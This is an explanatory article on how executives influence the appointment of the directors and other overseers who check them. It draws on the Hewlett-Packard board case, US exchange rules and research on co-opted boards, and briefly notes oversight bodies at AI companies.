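# Appointment of overseers by the executives they oversee

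## Who appoints overseers, and where executives enter the process

Overseers are people or bodies whose job includes checking a company's executives and, when necessary, opposing them. Directors are the most familiar, but trustees, committee members, auditors and outside evaluators can also be overseers. In many organisations, executives help choose their own overseers. A chief executive may suggest and interview a board candidate, for example, and later answer to that person. Economists and lawyers have studied this arrangement for decades, mostly at publicly traded American companies, because a director who owes a seat to the chief executive may be slower to object. The same concern now arises at artificial intelligence companies, several of which rely on boards, trusts or safety committees to restrain their executives.

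The appointment channel is the process by which an overseer gets and keeps a post. It includes who proposes a candidate, who vets and approves them, and who can later reappoint or remove them.

### A search at Hewlett-Packard

Léo Apotheker became chief executive of the computer maker Hewlett-Packard (HP) on 1 November 2010, and Ray Lane became its chairman the same day. That month, HP formed an ad hoc committee to help identify new directors, according to a company statement quoted in *How You Find New Directors* (2011). Its members were Lane, two other independent directors and Apotheker. In January 2011 four directors left the board and five joined. Posner, in *More on ISS/HP battle*, cited press reports that one of the five sat on a European board with Apotheker and that at least three had been customers of SAP, the German software company where he had worked for two decades.

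Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), which advises investors on how to vote, told shareholders to vote against three sitting directors because they had let the chief executive take part. Lane (2011) replied in an angry letter to shareholders that the ad hoc group had no power to select or nominate anyone. He wrote that it collected names, much as a recruitment firm would, and that the board's regular nominating committee then reviewed every one. He also told a reporter that he knew the five better than Apotheker did. Bloomberg's *Hewlett-Packard Shareholders Vote Against Executive Compensation Packages* (2011) reported that shareholders elected the full slate of 13 directors on 23 March.

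Six months after that vote, the new directors had to decide whether to keep Apotheker, who had helped to find them, as CEO. On 22 September 2011 the board replaced him with Meg Whitman, one of the five new directors. HP (2011) announced that he had stepped down, but according to the Associated Press account in KQED's *Meg Whitman Replaces Apotheker as HP CEO*, the board fired him after 11 months.

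So taking part in the search for directors does not guarantee a chief executive protection. The case is not clear-cut, though, because if the five new directors felt they owed their seats to anyone, it may not have been Apotheker. Lane said he knew them best, and he defended Apotheker's removal and became executive chairman afterward.

### From candidate to director

A board of directors hires the chief executive, sets that person's pay, approves large strategic moves and reviews the accounts. Fortune's *How Hewlett-Packard lost its way* (2012) called choosing the chief executive the most important task of HP's directors. People disagree about how much of a board's other work is oversight. In Wachtell Lipton's *Corporate Governance Adrift* (2011), Martin Lipton, a corporate lawyer who served on the committee behind the New York Stock Exchange's current governance rules, treated it as an unsettled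 policy question whether a board exists mainly to monitor the chief executive or to advise on strategy. Much of the dispute over appointments stems from this question, because a chief executive has an obvious claim to help choose advisers but a much weaker one to help choose inspectors, and the same directors do both jobs.

Filling a seat starts with somebody coming up with names. Ferri, Ou and Wang (2025), in *Searching for Directors*, worked out who does so from the filings of listed US companies. Since 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal market regulator, has required companies to disclose what kind of person or firm recommended each new independent director. Of 20,746 such directors who joined boards between 2010 and 2019, the researchers could find a source for only 5,590, or 26.9%. Search firms, which companies pay to find candidates, had recommended 42.0%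 of these. Sitting independent directors accounted for 28.9%, the chief executive for 14.7% and other executives for 5.2%. (Most of the rest came through contracts with investors or through mergers, and some directors had more than one source.)

These figures probably understate the share for executives. In comparing appointments within the same company, the researchers found that the source was missing more often when the new director had a direct connection to the chief executive. Even among search firms' candidates, about 26% already had a direct connection to the board, and in 70% of those cases the connection was to the chief executive, so roughly 18% of all search-firm picks had a direct connection to the chief executive. An independent director who recommends a friend may also have joined the board on the chief executive's recommendation.

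A board might take the chief executive's suggestions because chief executives know better candidates than the directors do, or because powerful ones use their influence to bring in people they expect to be friendly. Ferri and colleagues found more support for the second explanation. Directors whom executives had recommended had less board experience and smaller networks than those whom independent directors had recommended, and no stronger executive experience. Directors recommended by executives were also more common where the chief executive chaired the board. The researchers make no causal claim, and they could study only the minority of appointments with a disclosed source. A board might also reasonably value things that no database records, such as whether a candidate can work with the person running the company.

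Vetting comes next, and it is probably the stage where an executive can have the most influence with the least evidence of it. Lane asserted that most companies, if not all, involve the chief executive in identifying and vetting candidates. He was defending his own board, but the practice is common enough that nobody in the HP dispute treated it as unusual. A chief executive who is lukewarm about a candidate after an interview does not need a vote to block the appointment, since the committee can move to the next name. Studies based on filings cannot count these rejections, because filings list only the people who got seats.

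Candidates can adjust their behavior before anyone rejects them. *Rethinking the Boardroom* (Krishnamachari, Rajgopal and Iyengar, 2025) reports on a Columbia Business School workshop of directors, investors and legal scholars, where one participant said that the first board seat is the hardest to get, "and you don't get it by being a pitbull." The remark is anecdotal, though the workshop's participants know the process at first hand.

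The board's nominating committee finds new directors and proposes them to the full board. The chief executive usually sits on the full board and votes on its decisions, including the criteria that the committee must apply. Executives can also influence the choice through the information they provide. Krishnamachari and colleagues note that directors typically have no staff of their own and depend on what management tells them. A committee that learns from management what the company needs next will look for a director who fits that description.

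Shareholders vote last, and in an ordinary year the ballot lists one board nominee for each seat and the company pays for the campaign. HP's five new directors had served for about two months before shareholders first voted on them. Investors were unhappy that spring, but they showed it by rejecting the executives' pay packages, 50% to 48%, in a non-binding vote. An ISS executive told Bloomberg that most shareholders would not also vote against board members.

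Directors keep their seats mostly by being renominated. They stand for election every year at many companies and every three years at others, and sitting members nearly always return if they want to. *Why Boards Should Get the C-suite's Input on Board Composition* (2023), from the business research group The Conference Board, reports on a survey of more than 600 senior executives conducted with the accounting firm PwC. In the survey, 20% of chief executives thought that two or more of their directors should go, compared with 69% of finance chiefs, 76% of chief legal officers and 82% of heads of human resources. The Conference Board suggests that one reason for the gap is that chief executives probably had a larger part in recruiting those directors. It adds that they also spend more time with the board and may judge it better. The survey cannot separate the two explanations.

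Directors are rarely removed mid-term. Under the law of Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, shareholders can vote a director out but fellow directors ordinarily cannot. Fellow directors can leave the person off the next slate of nominees, or warn them that they intend to. A chief executive who finds a director tiresome can raise the matter privately with the chair, and the director's departure will appear in the public record as a retirement.

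### What formal independence covers

Stock exchanges require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors, and they define independence by ties of work, money and family. Under the NYSE manual, the board must determine that a director has no material relationship with the company. Certain ties disqualify a director whatever the board decides. A director is not independent if, within the past three years, the company has employed them or had a close relative of theirs as an executive officer. Directors are also disqualified if they received more than $120,000 in direct pay from the company, apart from directors' fees, in any twelve months of that period. The same applies if they currently work for a business whose dealings with the company exceed the greater of $1 million or 2% of that business's revenue. Other tests cover the company's auditors and executives who sit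 on each other's pay committees.

A director who passes these tests has formal independence. The tests cover almost entirely ties to the company rather than to the person who runs it, and none covers who proposed the director. At HP, having bought software from SAP while Apotheker worked there did not give a new director a tie to HP, and sharing a seat with him on another company's board is not in itself disqualifying. Lane could therefore write that all five new directors were independent by every standard in use, and ISS also classified them as independent. They still lacked independence of appointment, which would require that the chief executive had no part in how they reached the board.

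Lipton argued that friends of the chief executive can and should serve as independent directors, because a board of strangers often works badly and a sensible person will not join a board without knowing its members. He advised companies for a living, but his point about strangers is fair. It supports having directors who know the chief executive, but it less clearly supports letting the chief executive choose which acquaintances join the board.

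### The 2003 rules and what they leave open

For much of the twentieth century, chief executives of large American companies commonly picked their own directors, and the board and shareholders ratified the choice. Many boards had no nominating committee, and some had one that included the chief executive. In *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members* (1999), Shivdasani and Yermack found that companies with either arrangement appointed fewer independent outsiders and more outsiders with conflicts of interest. They also found that companies were starting to remove chief executives from the selection process before any stock exchange required it.

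The accounting scandals at Enron and other companies led regulators to make that trend a requirement. On 4 November 2003 the SEC approved new governance rules for both big American exchanges. The NYSE (2003) rules require a nominating committee made up only of independent directors, whose duties include identifying candidates and either selecting nominees or recommending them to the board. The committee's charter should also give it sole authority to hire and dismiss any search firm. Nasdaq's rules were weaker, requiring only that independent directors approve nominations, according to Accounting Today's *SEC OKs New Nasdaq Governance* (2003). Two weeks later the SEC (2003) adopted its own rules requiring companies to disclose how their nominating committees work, including who recommended each candidate.

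These rules settled who must approve a nomination but left the earlier steps largely open. Lipton, who had helped to create the NYSE's version, stressed that nothing in it stops a chief executive from attending a committee meeting, recommending a candidate or asking the full board to discuss the matter, so long as the independent members make the final decision where the committee has sole authority. The chief executive may also interview candidates, and the full board can rewrite the committee's charter as long as it keeps the required minimum. A company may adopt stricter rules than the exchange's. CIO's *HP CEO Apotheker gets heat for board involvement* reported ISS's claim that HP had done so and then broken its own charter, a claim Lane flatly denied.

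Disclosure has not made up for this latitude by showing investors which directors came from the chief executive. For most independent directors of listed American companies, an outsider cannot find out who first proposed them. In a sample of 500 appointments from 2004, the first year of the SEC's rule, Ferri and colleagues found that companies named the source of 40%. The rate for 2010 to 2019 was lower, at the 26.9% given above. The researchers found only about a dozen SEC letters pressing companies on the point, and a company that receives one just has to correct its filing.

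The NYSE does not require an independent nominating committee at a controlled company, which is one where a single person, group or other company holds more than 50% of the votes for directors. Such a company is also exempt from having an independent board majority and an independent pay committee, but it must still have an audit committee and disclose that it is using the exemption. A founder whose shares carry extra votes can hold enough of the vote to make the company a controlled one. If that founder is also chief executive, they can elect the entire board with their own votes and don't need to influence the search for directors quietly.

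Other gaps are narrower. If a contract gives an investor or another party the right to name a director, that choice need not go through the nominating committee. After first selling shares to the public, a company has up to a year to make its nominating committee fully independent. The exchange rules do not apply to companies with no listed shares.

### Boards that choose their own successors

Every appointment channel described so far ultimately involves shareholders, even if their influence is weak. Nonprofit corporations have no shareholders. Some have members who elect the board, but many have a self-perpetuating board, in which the sitting directors choose their successors and decide which of them stay. A trust can work the same way. Its founding document names the first trustees and sets out how later ones are chosen, often by a vote of the existing trustees.

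An investor who thinks a company's directors are too soft on management can run rival candidates or buy enough shares to replace them, and that possibility may keep directors alert. Outsiders cannot replace a self-perpetuating board in either of these ways. A state attorney general can go to court over the misuse of charitable assets, and a judge can remove a trustee for a serious breach of duty, but these remedies are for wrongdoing and do not help against a director who is honest but too deferential.

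On a self-perpetuating board, where directors choose their successors, executives' influence depends on their role in the process. A chief executive with a seat votes on the people who will judge the chief executive, and an early bias towards management can last for a long time. If executives have no seat and the members find candidates themselves, the board can keep management out more firmly than a shareholder election would. Among AI developers, OpenAI has a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, whose board has a committee that can stop the release of a model. Anthropic has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its directors. Management's influence over such bodies depends heavily on who chose the first members and who suggested the later ones.

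## Why overseers chosen by an executive may oppose less

By the time HP's directors dismissed Apotheker, his record was easy to judge. Cases are harder when an overseer has doubts but no proof and has to decide whether raising them is worth the trouble.

### When objecting is worth the cost

Suppose an overseer suspects that a plan will do harm. Objecting carries a personal cost, such as a strained friendship or a lower chance of reappointment. The overseer objects when the probability of harm (p) times the size of the loss (L) exceeds that cost (c):

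p × L > c

The overseer therefore objects when the probability of harm is above c/L, the cost of objecting divided by the loss. Suppose the loss is 10. An overseer whose cost is 2 will object when the probability is above 20%, and one whose cost is 5 will object only when it is above 50%. Between 20% and 50%, only the overseer with the lower cost objects.

Both overseers object when the danger is obvious, so a board that fires a failing chief executive has given little evidence of how it would handle a 35% suspicion. They differ more when an objection might fail. Suppose each has only an even chance of stopping the plan. The expected benefit of objecting halves, so the first overseer now needs to be at least 40% sure of harm before objecting. The second never objects, even when certain of harm, because half of 10 is no more than the 5 it loses by objecting. A director who would speak up among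 sceptical colleagues may therefore keep quiet on a friendly board, where an objection is less likely to succeed.

Underestimating the danger has much the same effect as a high cost of objecting. An overseer with a cost of 2 who estimates the probability of harm at half its true value will object only when the true probability passes 40%. An outsider watching the votes could not distinguish this overseer from one who estimates the probability correctly but has a cost of 4. The difference matters for reform because job security might help the overseer with the higher cost but will not improve the other's judgment.

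Being chosen by an executive could affect an overseer's judgment, what the overseer stands to lose by opposing the executive, or both. The executive may choose agreeable people, and those chosen may feel grateful, have social ties to the executive, or hope for reappointment and further seats. Sharing responsibility for past decisions can also make overseers oppose less, whoever appointed them.

### Selecting people who already agree

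An executive who favours like-minded candidates does not need to pressure them later. Directors picked this way agreed with the executive before they joined, so they would vote the same way in a secret ballot or in their final term. Longer terms and protection from removal would not change their votes. The remedy is to keep the executive out of proposing and vetting candidates.

Researchers can rarely test this, because most directors leave no record of what they thought of a company before joining its board. *Hiring Cheerleaders* (Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy, 2012) examines sell-side analysts, who work for brokerage firms and publish ratings of companies' shares. Some later became independent directors of companies they had rated. These analysts had issued "buy" or "strong buy" ratings in 82.0% of their recommendations, compared with 56.9% for other analysts. They had also performed relatively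 poorly as analysts, which makes it hard to argue that boards wanted them for their insight. The companies that appointed them were more likely to have management on the nominating committee.

The analysts gave these ratings before they got their board seats, so gratitude for the seat cannot explain them. Ambition might, since an analyst who hoped for favours from a company had a reason to rate it generously. Whether or not ambition explains the ratings, the board gains a sympathetic director who counts as independent. The study is strong evidence about whom companies choose, but former analysts are a small and unusual group of directors, and their ratings do not show how they vote on the board.

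Shivdasani and Yermack found that share prices reacted significantly less well to a new independent director when the chief executive had taken part in the selection. Investors seem to expect less of directors chosen this way. These directors were also more likely to sit on many other boards, and even a sceptical director with many other seats may object less because they lack time to read the board papers.

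A chief executive can also reduce opposition by choosing directors for their expertise. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Strategic Director Appointments* (2022) points out that appointing friends and relatives invites scrutiny, and that chief executives can use their influence more subtly by nominating independent outsiders with particular skills and experience. For example, a chief executive who wants to grow by buying other companies could propose someone who built a career on acquisitions. That person may be able, honest and a stranger to the chief executive, yet still see less danger in the next acquisition than another director would. A ban on personal ties would not prevent such an appointment. To guard against it, a nominating committee would have to decide what expertise the board needs before hearing the chief executive's candidates, and without relying on management alone for that decision.

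### Gratitude for the seat

Even a director who doubts an executive's strategy may go easy on that executive out of gratitude for the job. Because gratitude is personal, it is likely to make the director defer to that executive even with nothing more to gain, and to lapse when the executive leaves. A director chosen for sharing the executive's strategy would probably keep defending it under a successor. Screening candidates for their opinions does not prevent gratitude. Having someone other than the executive offer the seat helps more, provided the candidate knows who made the offer.

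In *The CEO, the Board of Directors and Executive Compensation*, Main, O'Reilly and Wade (1995) looked for this kind of reciprocity in decisions about pay. A committee of directors sets the chief executive's pay, and its chair has a good deal of influence over the result. The researchers found that chief executives of large American companies earned more when the chair was appointed after they took office rather than before, as one would expect if chairs were returning a favour.

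Pay is a good place to look for boards' generosity towards executives because it can be measured in money. In *Managerial Power and Rent Extraction in the Design of Executive Compensation*, Bebchuk, Fried and Walker (2002) propose a "managerial power" view, in which boards do not bargain with executives at arm's length. Economists had mostly assumed that boards design pay to serve shareholders.

The finding supports the general claim that overseers who arrive after the chief executive are more generous, but it is weak evidence that gratitude is the reason. A chair who arrived later may have got the post because they already believed in high pay. A chief executive strong enough to influence the appointment might also have won a large package from any committee. Later studies of co-opted directors extend the comparison between earlier and later arrivals to whole boards.

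### Social ties and the disapproval of peers

Friendship with the chief executive makes it harder for a director to object, regardless of who proposed the director. Taking the executive out of the nominating process is therefore only a partial remedy, because a search firm may also put forward one of the executive's friends. A company could also count personal ties when it judges independence, and it could have directors meet regularly without executives present, so that they can raise doubts before having to do so in front of a friend.

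People outside the company may also punish a director who opposes its management. In *Keeping Directors In Line*, Westphal and Khanna (2003) looked for signs of this among directors who had taken part in changes that gave a board more control over management. They call the punishment social distancing, meaning that fellow directors informally treat someone as less a part of the group. They surveyed directors and chief executives at companies in the Forbes 500, a list of large American companies, and combined the answers with records of who had taken part in four kinds of governance change.

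Directors who had taken part in these changes reported more social distancing on the other boards where they served. The effect was strongest for directors of low or middling status in the corporate elite, while those at the top seem to have been better able to withstand a reputation for being difficult. Directors who had recently experienced distancing, directly or indirectly, were then less likely to take part in further changes. Punishing a few directors could therefore also deter others who were not punished.

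This punishment happens on other boards, so the company where the director spoke up cannot prevent it. The company could look for people with no other corporate seats, or whose standing does not depend on other directors' approval, but they may know less about running a large company. The study measures the penalty more directly than most research on boards, which has to infer it from outcomes. However, part of the evidence is people's own reports of how colleagues treated them, and directors who push for change may also be abrasive in ways that would make them unpopular anyway.

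Chu and Davis (2016) found that in the twentieth century a dense network of shared directors linked nearly every major American corporation, with an "inner circle" of well-connected people at its centre. In the 2000s companies' preference for such people weakened, and the inner circle disappeared. The penalty an outspoken director faces from other boards should weaken when boards share fewer members, so the 2003 result may overstate that risk today. The change does not remove friendships within a single board.

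Norms among directors can also work to executives' disadvantage. In *Defections from the Inner Circle*, Westphal and Zajac proposed that chief executives who sit on other companies' boards usually protect the chief executives there, but that one whose own board has tightened its control may bring the practice to those other boards. They tested the idea on about ten years of data from large American corporations. If they are right, having another company's chief executive as a director does not always benefit management.

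### Keeping a seat and winning the next one

An overseer who wants another term has to consider the views of the people who decide on it. If this keeps overseers quiet, they should be most cautious shortly before renewal and freer to object in a last term, and those with long careers ahead should be more cautious than those near retirement. A single long term without renewal would remove the motive within one company, as would leaving renewal to people the overseer does not check, but a director could still hope for a seat at another company.

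Westphal and Stern (2007) studied this wider market for board seats in *Flattery will get you everywhere (especially if you are a male caucasian)*. They surveyed 760 outside directors at 300 large and medium-sized American companies. They asked about ingratiation (compliments, personal favours and pointing out shared opinions), monitoring (such as criticising a strategic proposal from management) and giving advice over the previous twelve months. Conner (2007), in *Butter Your Way to the Top*, notes that the directors reported both how they treated their colleagues and how their colleagues treated them.

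For the next two years the researchers tracked which directors gained a seat on a board where a fellow director was chief executive or sat on the nominating committee. About 22% of the directors (169 of 760) gained at least one such seat. Directors who had monitored management more were less likely to gain one. According to Emerald Group Publishing's summary of the study, a couple of extra compliments, one more personal favour and one fewer disagreement on strategy over a year raised the chance by more than 70%. Giving advice seven times a year rather than twice raised it by about 30%.

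Serving on the board of a successful company made little or no difference. Women and members of ethnic minorities gained less than white men from ingratiation and advice, and lost more from monitoring. In the survey, 20 of the 131 women (about 15%) and 11 of the 81 members of ethnic minorities (about 14%) received an appointment of this kind.

The study has a better design than a single survey because it measured behaviour first and appointments afterwards. The researchers controlled for friendship, management experience, social status and how much the directors saw of each other, and they checked whether the results held after Enron. The directors who monitored less may still have differed in ways that a questionnaire misses. For example, some may have been easier to work with, which a nominating committee could reasonably want.

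The study includes board seats gained through a colleague on a nominating committee as well as those gained through a chief executive. If independent directors on such committees also prefer pleasant colleagues to critical ones, a reform that lets them make the selection does not fully solve the problem. Other work, however, suggests that chief executives play a particular role. *Set up for a Fall* describes a series of studies, including this one, in which flattering a chief executive made that person more likely to recommend the flatterer for a board seat at another company.

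When directors who monitor less are offered more board seats, the effects of incentive and selection are hard to separate. Ambitious directors learn to monitor less, and those who monitor anyway receive fewer seats. Because of this selection, quiet directors would be overrepresented among those with the most seats even if nobody changed their behaviour.

### Shared responsibility for earlier decisions

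Overseers who approved a plan have to admit a mistake if they later condemn it. They may therefore interpret bad news about it too optimistically, or see the danger but fear for their reputation. They are likely to be reluctant to reopen decisions they took part in, but as tough as other overseers on new proposals. This reluctance is likely to grow with time on the board, and to affect even overseers whom the executive had no part in choosing.

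Changing who appoints directors would not help much here. A better remedy is to have people who took no part in a decision review it, for instance by forming a committee of newer directors or replacing some members at regular intervals. The four studies of analysts, pay committees, social punishment and ingratiation do not isolate this mechanism, so the case for it here rests on reasoning alone.

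Being new can also make it easier for an overseer to oppose the executive. HP's five new directors may have owed something to Apotheker, but they had not voted to hire him, so dismissing him did not require them to admit a mistake, as it did for the directors who had approved his appointment. A new overseer can therefore feel indebted to the executive but have no hiring decision to defend, and which of these matters more will depend on what is being decided.

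### How a successful executive bargains for a weaker board

None of this explains why sitting directors would let an executive influence appointments. Hermalin and Weisbach (1998) offered an answer in *Endogenously chosen boards of directors and their monitoring of the CEO*. They asked how a board could monitor a chief executive effectively when that person partly controls who joins it. Their model treats the board's independence as the result of a bargain.

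1. The directors begin with an estimate of the chief executive's ability and revise it as they see the company's results.
2. They compare the estimate with what they would expect from a replacement. If the incumbent looks worse, they make a change. If the incumbent looks better, they want to keep this person, who now has bargaining power. The power grows with the gap between the incumbent and the likely successors.
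3. The chief executive and the sitting directors negotiate, openly or tacitly, over who will fill vacancies. The chief executive wants less independent directors, because a closer look at their performance could end in dismissal.
4. The new board decides how hard to monitor. Less independent directors find monitoring more costly or less worthwhile, so they do less of it.
5. If monitoring turns up bad enough news, the board replaces the chief executive. A board that looks less is less likely to find such news.

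The numbers from the earlier illustration fit this sequence. Suppose a replacement would be worth 0 to the company, a good incumbent 10 and a bad one minus 10. An investigation reveals for certain whether the incumbent is good or bad. If the directors would otherwise keep the incumbent, investigating is worth 10 times the probability that the incumbent is bad. Investigating costs an independent board 2 and a friendly board 5.

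After several good years, the directors put the chance of a bad incumbent at 10%. An investigation is then worth only 1, so neither board would carry one out. The chief executive asks for friendlier directors, and the board agrees because this seems harmless, while losing someone with an expected value of 8 would be a serious setback. Then results worsen and the chance of a bad incumbent rises to 40%. An investigation is now worth 4, which would have been enough for the old board but is not enough for the new one. The friendly board never investigates, because the information is never worth more than 5. It replaces the chief executive only when the public record alone makes a replacement look better.

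In the model, the decline in monitoring under a friendly board is partly harmless, because a chief executive with a good record is less likely to need replacing. The danger comes later, if the chief executive's success ends but the board it produced remains. The directors need not be corrupt or even grateful to the chief executive for this to happen, since each side makes a bargain that looks sensible at the time.

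It also means that success can make a board friendly, as well as the other way round. Someone comparing companies might find friendly boards at successful ones and conclude that friendliness does no harm. In their later survey of research, *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution*, Hermalin and Weisbach (2003) reported that board composition had no relation to corporate performance, although it correlated with decisions about replacing chief executives, acquisitions, takeover defences and executive pay. They also found that boards seem to change with the chief executive's bargaining power. That fits their model but does not rule out the other routes, which could operate within the same bargain.

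When a rule requires a minimum number of independent directors, the chief executive cannot negotiate over that part of the board's composition. The chief executive can still ask for higher pay instead, or for sympathetic directors who satisfy the rule. A rule on appointments will therefore be more effective if it covers who proposes candidates as well as how many must be formally independent.

### When a friendly board may hear more

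The best argument for friendly directors is that overseers can object only to what they know about, and much of what directors know comes from the chief executive. Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, model a board that both advises and monitors the chief executive. A chief executive who shares information gets better advice but also makes it easier for the board to interfere. A more independent board is more likely to interfere, so the chief executive may tell it less. A friendlier board monitors less harshly but may learn more, which can leave shareholders better off.

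Whether a friendly board prevents more harm than an independent one depends on how many more problems it hears about. Suppose there are 100 problems, each of which could cause a loss of 10, with probabilities of harm spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Suppose also that an objection always works, and that the independent board objects when the expected loss exceeds 2, while the friendly board is more reluctant and objects only when it exceeds 5. If the independent board knew of all 100 problems, it would object to those with a probability above 20% and prevent an expected loss of 480. With the same knowledge, the friendly board would object only to those above 50% and prevent 375. It therefore has to hear about 28% more problems to do as well, or 77 if the independent board hears of 60. This is only an illustration, and it leaves out the value of the friendly board's better advice, which would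 reduce the number of problems it needs to hear about.

The calculation also assumes that the additional problems are typical, but executives have reason to be selective about what they disclose. If a chief executive tells the friendly board about more small risks but still hides the plans it would block, the board's objections prevent no more harm than before. The benefit is most likely to outweigh weaker monitoring when the executive has information directors cannot get elsewhere, when their advice can improve the decision, and when the executive and the shareholders mostly want the same thing. It is least likely to when the executive has something serious to conceal, or when directors have their own staff and a right to see the company's records.

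*External Networking*, a study which found that companies with powerful chief executives add more directors connected to those executives, lists several other innocent reasons for appointing people the chief executive knows. Besides knowing better candidates, a chief executive with a wide network may make the search cheaper. A nominating committee can rarely check such reasons, so they are hard to dismiss in any single case.

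Adams and Ferreira's argument supports friendly directors more than it supports letting the executive choose them. Shareholders in their model would accept some friendliness in return for information, but a chief executive who wants to avoid interference would prefer a friendlier board than shareholders would. The argument is even weaker for overseers who check but do not advise. An auditor has little advice to offer in exchange for candour, and a right to inspect the accounts provides information more reliably than good relations with the people who keep them.

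## How co-option is measured and what the main studies found

To test whether directors who join under a chief executive object less, researchers have to sort thousands of directors by how they got their seats. Company filings often leave out who proposed a director, but they show when the director joined. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, base their measures on that date. They call a director co-opted if he or she joined after the current chief executive took office, reasoning that the chief executive probably had some say in the appointment. The label covers both formally independent directors and directors who are company employees.

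### The formulas

The main measure is a simple share of seats:

Co-option = number of co-opted directors ÷ board size

A director who joined last month probably has less influence than one who has worked alongside the chief executive for six years. The second version therefore weights directors by their time on the board:

Tenure-weighted co-option = total years served by co-opted directors ÷ total years served by all directors

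The third measure counts the formally independent directors whom the chief executive found already in place:

Non-co-opted independence = number of independent directors who joined before the chief executive took office ÷ board size

Board size here counts every director, so a chief executive who sits on the board adds one to the denominator of the first and third fractions. Coles and colleagues don't say whether that seat can also count as co-opted. Taken literally, their definition counts it if the chief executive joined the board even a few weeks after taking office, but not if they joined on or before the day they took office. The example below treats the seat as not co-opted. A board that includes its chief executive then can't reach a co-option of 1, although the researchers give 1 as the maximum and estimate effects for a fully co-opted board. The average board in their data had just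 under ten members, so the choice changes co-option by about a tenth.

A hypothetical board has nine seats, one held by the chief executive and eight by formally independent directors. Five of those eight directors joined after the chief executive took office.

| | Not co-opted | Co-opted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formally independent | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Not independent | 1 (the chief executive) | 0 | 1 |
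| Total | 4 | 5 | 9 |

Eight of the board's nine members (89%) are formally independent, five (56%) are co-opted, and three (33%) are both independent and not co-opted. By a stock exchange's standards, this board is about as independent as it can be while the chief executive has a seat, but most of its members joined after the chief executive took office.

Weighting by tenure lowers the figure. Suppose the chief executive joined the board on taking office four years ago. The five newer directors have served 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3 years, for a total of 10, and the three longer-serving directors have served 7, 9 and 10 years, for a total of 26. Adding the chief executive's four years brings the board's total to 40, so tenure-weighted co-option is 10/40, or 25%.

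If one of the three older directors now retires and an independent newcomer takes the seat, co-option rises to 6/9 and non-co-opted independence falls to 2/9, while formal independence stays at 8/9. In the companies that Coles and colleagues studied, formal independence likewise stayed at around 69% however long the chief executive had served, while co-option rose year by year.

Co-option also falls to zero, or close to it, when a new chief executive takes over, even if the rest of the board stays the same. At HP, the directors who had joined under Apotheker stopped counting as co-opted on the day Whitman replaced him, although she had already served on the board with them for eight months.

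### The 2014 study

Coles and colleagues applied these measures to companies in the S&P 1500, a group of large, medium-sized and small listed American companies, from 1996 to 2010. Their co-option data covered 18,196 company-years (one company in one year each). On average, 69% of directors were formally independent, 47% were co-opted, and 34% were independent and not co-opted. Co-option and formal independence were almost uncorrelated (−0.07), so either one is a poor predictor of the other.

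The main regressions compare each company with itself in different years, so the result cannot arise just because companies that have always paid lavishly also have co-opted boards. The researchers also controlled for formal independence, the chief executive's time in office and, depending on the outcome, variables such as company size and stock returns. They report many effects for a one-standard-deviation increase in co-option, which is 0.32, or about three seats on an average board.

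**Dismissals.** The researchers first looked at turnover-performance sensitivity, which is how much more likely a chief executive is to be replaced when the company does badly. They measured performance as the company's stock return over the previous year minus the market's return. They matched each departure with the board in place before it. For example, if a company held its annual meeting in March and the chief executive left in February, they used the board elected the year before.

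Their regression has this form:

log-odds of a forced departure = a + (b + c × co-option) × return + d × co-option + controls

The estimate for b was −2.15, so poor returns make a forced departure more likely. The estimate for c was +2.02, so co-option cancels much of that effect. These coefficients imply that trailing the market by 20 percentage points raises the odds of a forced departure by about 54% when no director is co-opted, about 27% at the average level of co-option, and about 3% when the whole board is co-opted. The researchers calculated that sensitivity to returns falls by almost two-thirds when co-option rises one standard deviation above its average.

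The estimate depends on a crude definition of a forced departure. Companies often describe dismissals as voluntary, so Coles and colleagues counted every departure of a chief executive under 60 as forced and every departure at 60 or older as voluntary. This rule misclassifies a 52-year-old who leaves for a better job and a 63-year-old whom the board dismisses. Researchers can now use a better source, *Database of CEO Turnover* (Gentry, 2021), which sorts departures from S&P 1500 companies between 2000 and 2018 by reason.

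The comparison within companies also left only 2,152 company-years, because companies that never had a forced departure add no information to the regression. When the researchers instead compared companies within industries, they could use a much larger sample and found very similar results.

The estimate for d was large and positive, which means that at ordinary levels of performance, forced departures were more common under highly co-opted boards. This may be partly because a departure comes at the end of a chief executive's tenure, when co-option has had longest to build up, although the regression controls for tenure. The study is therefore evidence that departures depend less on performance when co-option is high, but not that chief executives with co-opted boards leave less often. *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research*, a review of the field, cites separate 2019 work by Chen and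 colleagues for the finding that co-opted directors make dismissal less likely.

A one-standard-deviation rise in co-option was associated with about 7% more pay for the chief executive, or roughly $345,000 a year. Boards with more co-opted directors do not seem to have paid more to compensate the chief executive for bearing more risk. Coles and colleagues found that, if anything, the chief executive's wealth was less sensitive to the share price when co-option was higher, though the estimate was only borderline significant.

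**Investment.** Spending on buildings, equipment and other physical assets was higher by about 3% of its average for the same rise in co-option. This is the weakest of the three findings. It lost statistical significance when the researchers compared companies within the same industry, and they say they cannot tell whether the extra investment was bad for shareholders. An executive who wants to run a larger company would invest more under a lenient board, but so would one whose board had come to understand a good long-term plan.

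### Why formal independence predicted less

Formal independence did little to explain dismissals or pay in these regressions. Coles and colleagues suspected that it mixed two kinds of director who behave differently, so they split it according to when each director had joined:

Formal independence = co-opted independence + non-co-opted independence

They then reran the regressions with each part. The table shows their estimates as the effect of one more seat of each kind on a board of nine.

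| Outcome | One more co-opted independent director | One more non-co-opted independent director |
|---|---|---|
| Link between poor returns and forced departure | Weaker | Stronger |
| Chief executive's annual pay | About 3% higher | About 2% lower |
| Chief executive's gain from a 1% rise in the share price | About $56,000 lower | About $40,000 higher |
| Physical investment as a share of assets | About 0.06 percentage points higher | About 0.07 percentage points lower |

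Independent directors who joined before the chief executive and those who joined afterwards were associated with opposite results on every outcome, and the average board had about as many of one kind as of the other, so counting them together hides the difference. On the nine-seat board above, formal independence would be 8/9 whether all eight independent directors had joined before the chief executive or all eight had joined afterwards. If the timing matters, formal independence cannot predict much.

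The split also shows that the co-option results were not due to company insiders. Co-opted independent directors had a clear effect on pay, but co-opted directors who were not formally independent did not. Even among directors who met the exchange's independence tests, those who joined after the chief executive took office behaved differently from those who joined before.

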